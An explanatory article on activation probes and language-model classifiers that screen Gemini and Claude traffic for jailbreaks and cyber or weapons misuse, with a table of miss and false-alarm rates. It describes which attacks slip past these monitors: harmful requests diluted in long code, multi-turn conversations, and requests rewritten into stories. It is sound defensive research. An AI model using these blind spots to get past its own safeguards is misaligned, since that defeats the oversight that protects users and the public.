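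All figures in the table are percentages. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The "rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another Gemini model worked into a story.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
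| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The mean probe fails on long attacks because the code dilutes the harmful request. The EMA probe avoids this dilution by taking the highest running average, but a long harmless prompt then has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of pushing the average over the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. In the test, the EMA probe flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

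Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further tests. It takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result, which also avoids dilution. The probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks, even though it was not trained on long prompts.

Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, produced another probe with a similar overall error. A probe's design mattered far more than the random starting point of its training, although Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

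The rolling probe handled length better but still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. Some of these misses were due to the threshold, because the rule for choosing it counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Even with this weighting, the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts. If it blocked prompts by itself, it would refuse 7,000 of every million such prompts.

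Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which a probe decides the prompts with clearly high or low scores and a language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Poor resistance to attackers remains the main weakness. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive, but the rewriting model made only one attempt at each request and got no feedback from the detector. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

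Kramár and colleagues say this work informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates come from assembled test sets, not from that deployment, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's refusal rate on live traffic.

### Probes in the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "real-time classifier guards" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. That term could cover probes, separate language models or both. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the model's cyber safeguards use a probe to screen the activations of all traffic and send flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. This matches the design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the account is second-hand.

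A developer may accept more false positives when a model is more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber skills, so its classifiers block some harmless requests. These classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

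Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. They describe the first stage as a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation is about biology, but do not say whether it reads activations. Anthropic's first stage screens for attempts to obtain harmful information rather than for a sensitive topic.

None of the Anthropic and Google papers discussed here reports deploying a pure anomaly detector. The probes in these papers cover only the topics they were trained on, so a probe for chemical weapons is not designed to catch a jailbreak that asks for help with fraud. An anomaly detector might cover more topics, but to match Anthropic's refusal rate, it would have to flag no more than about one exchange in 2,000 on traffic that includes code, long documents and many languages.
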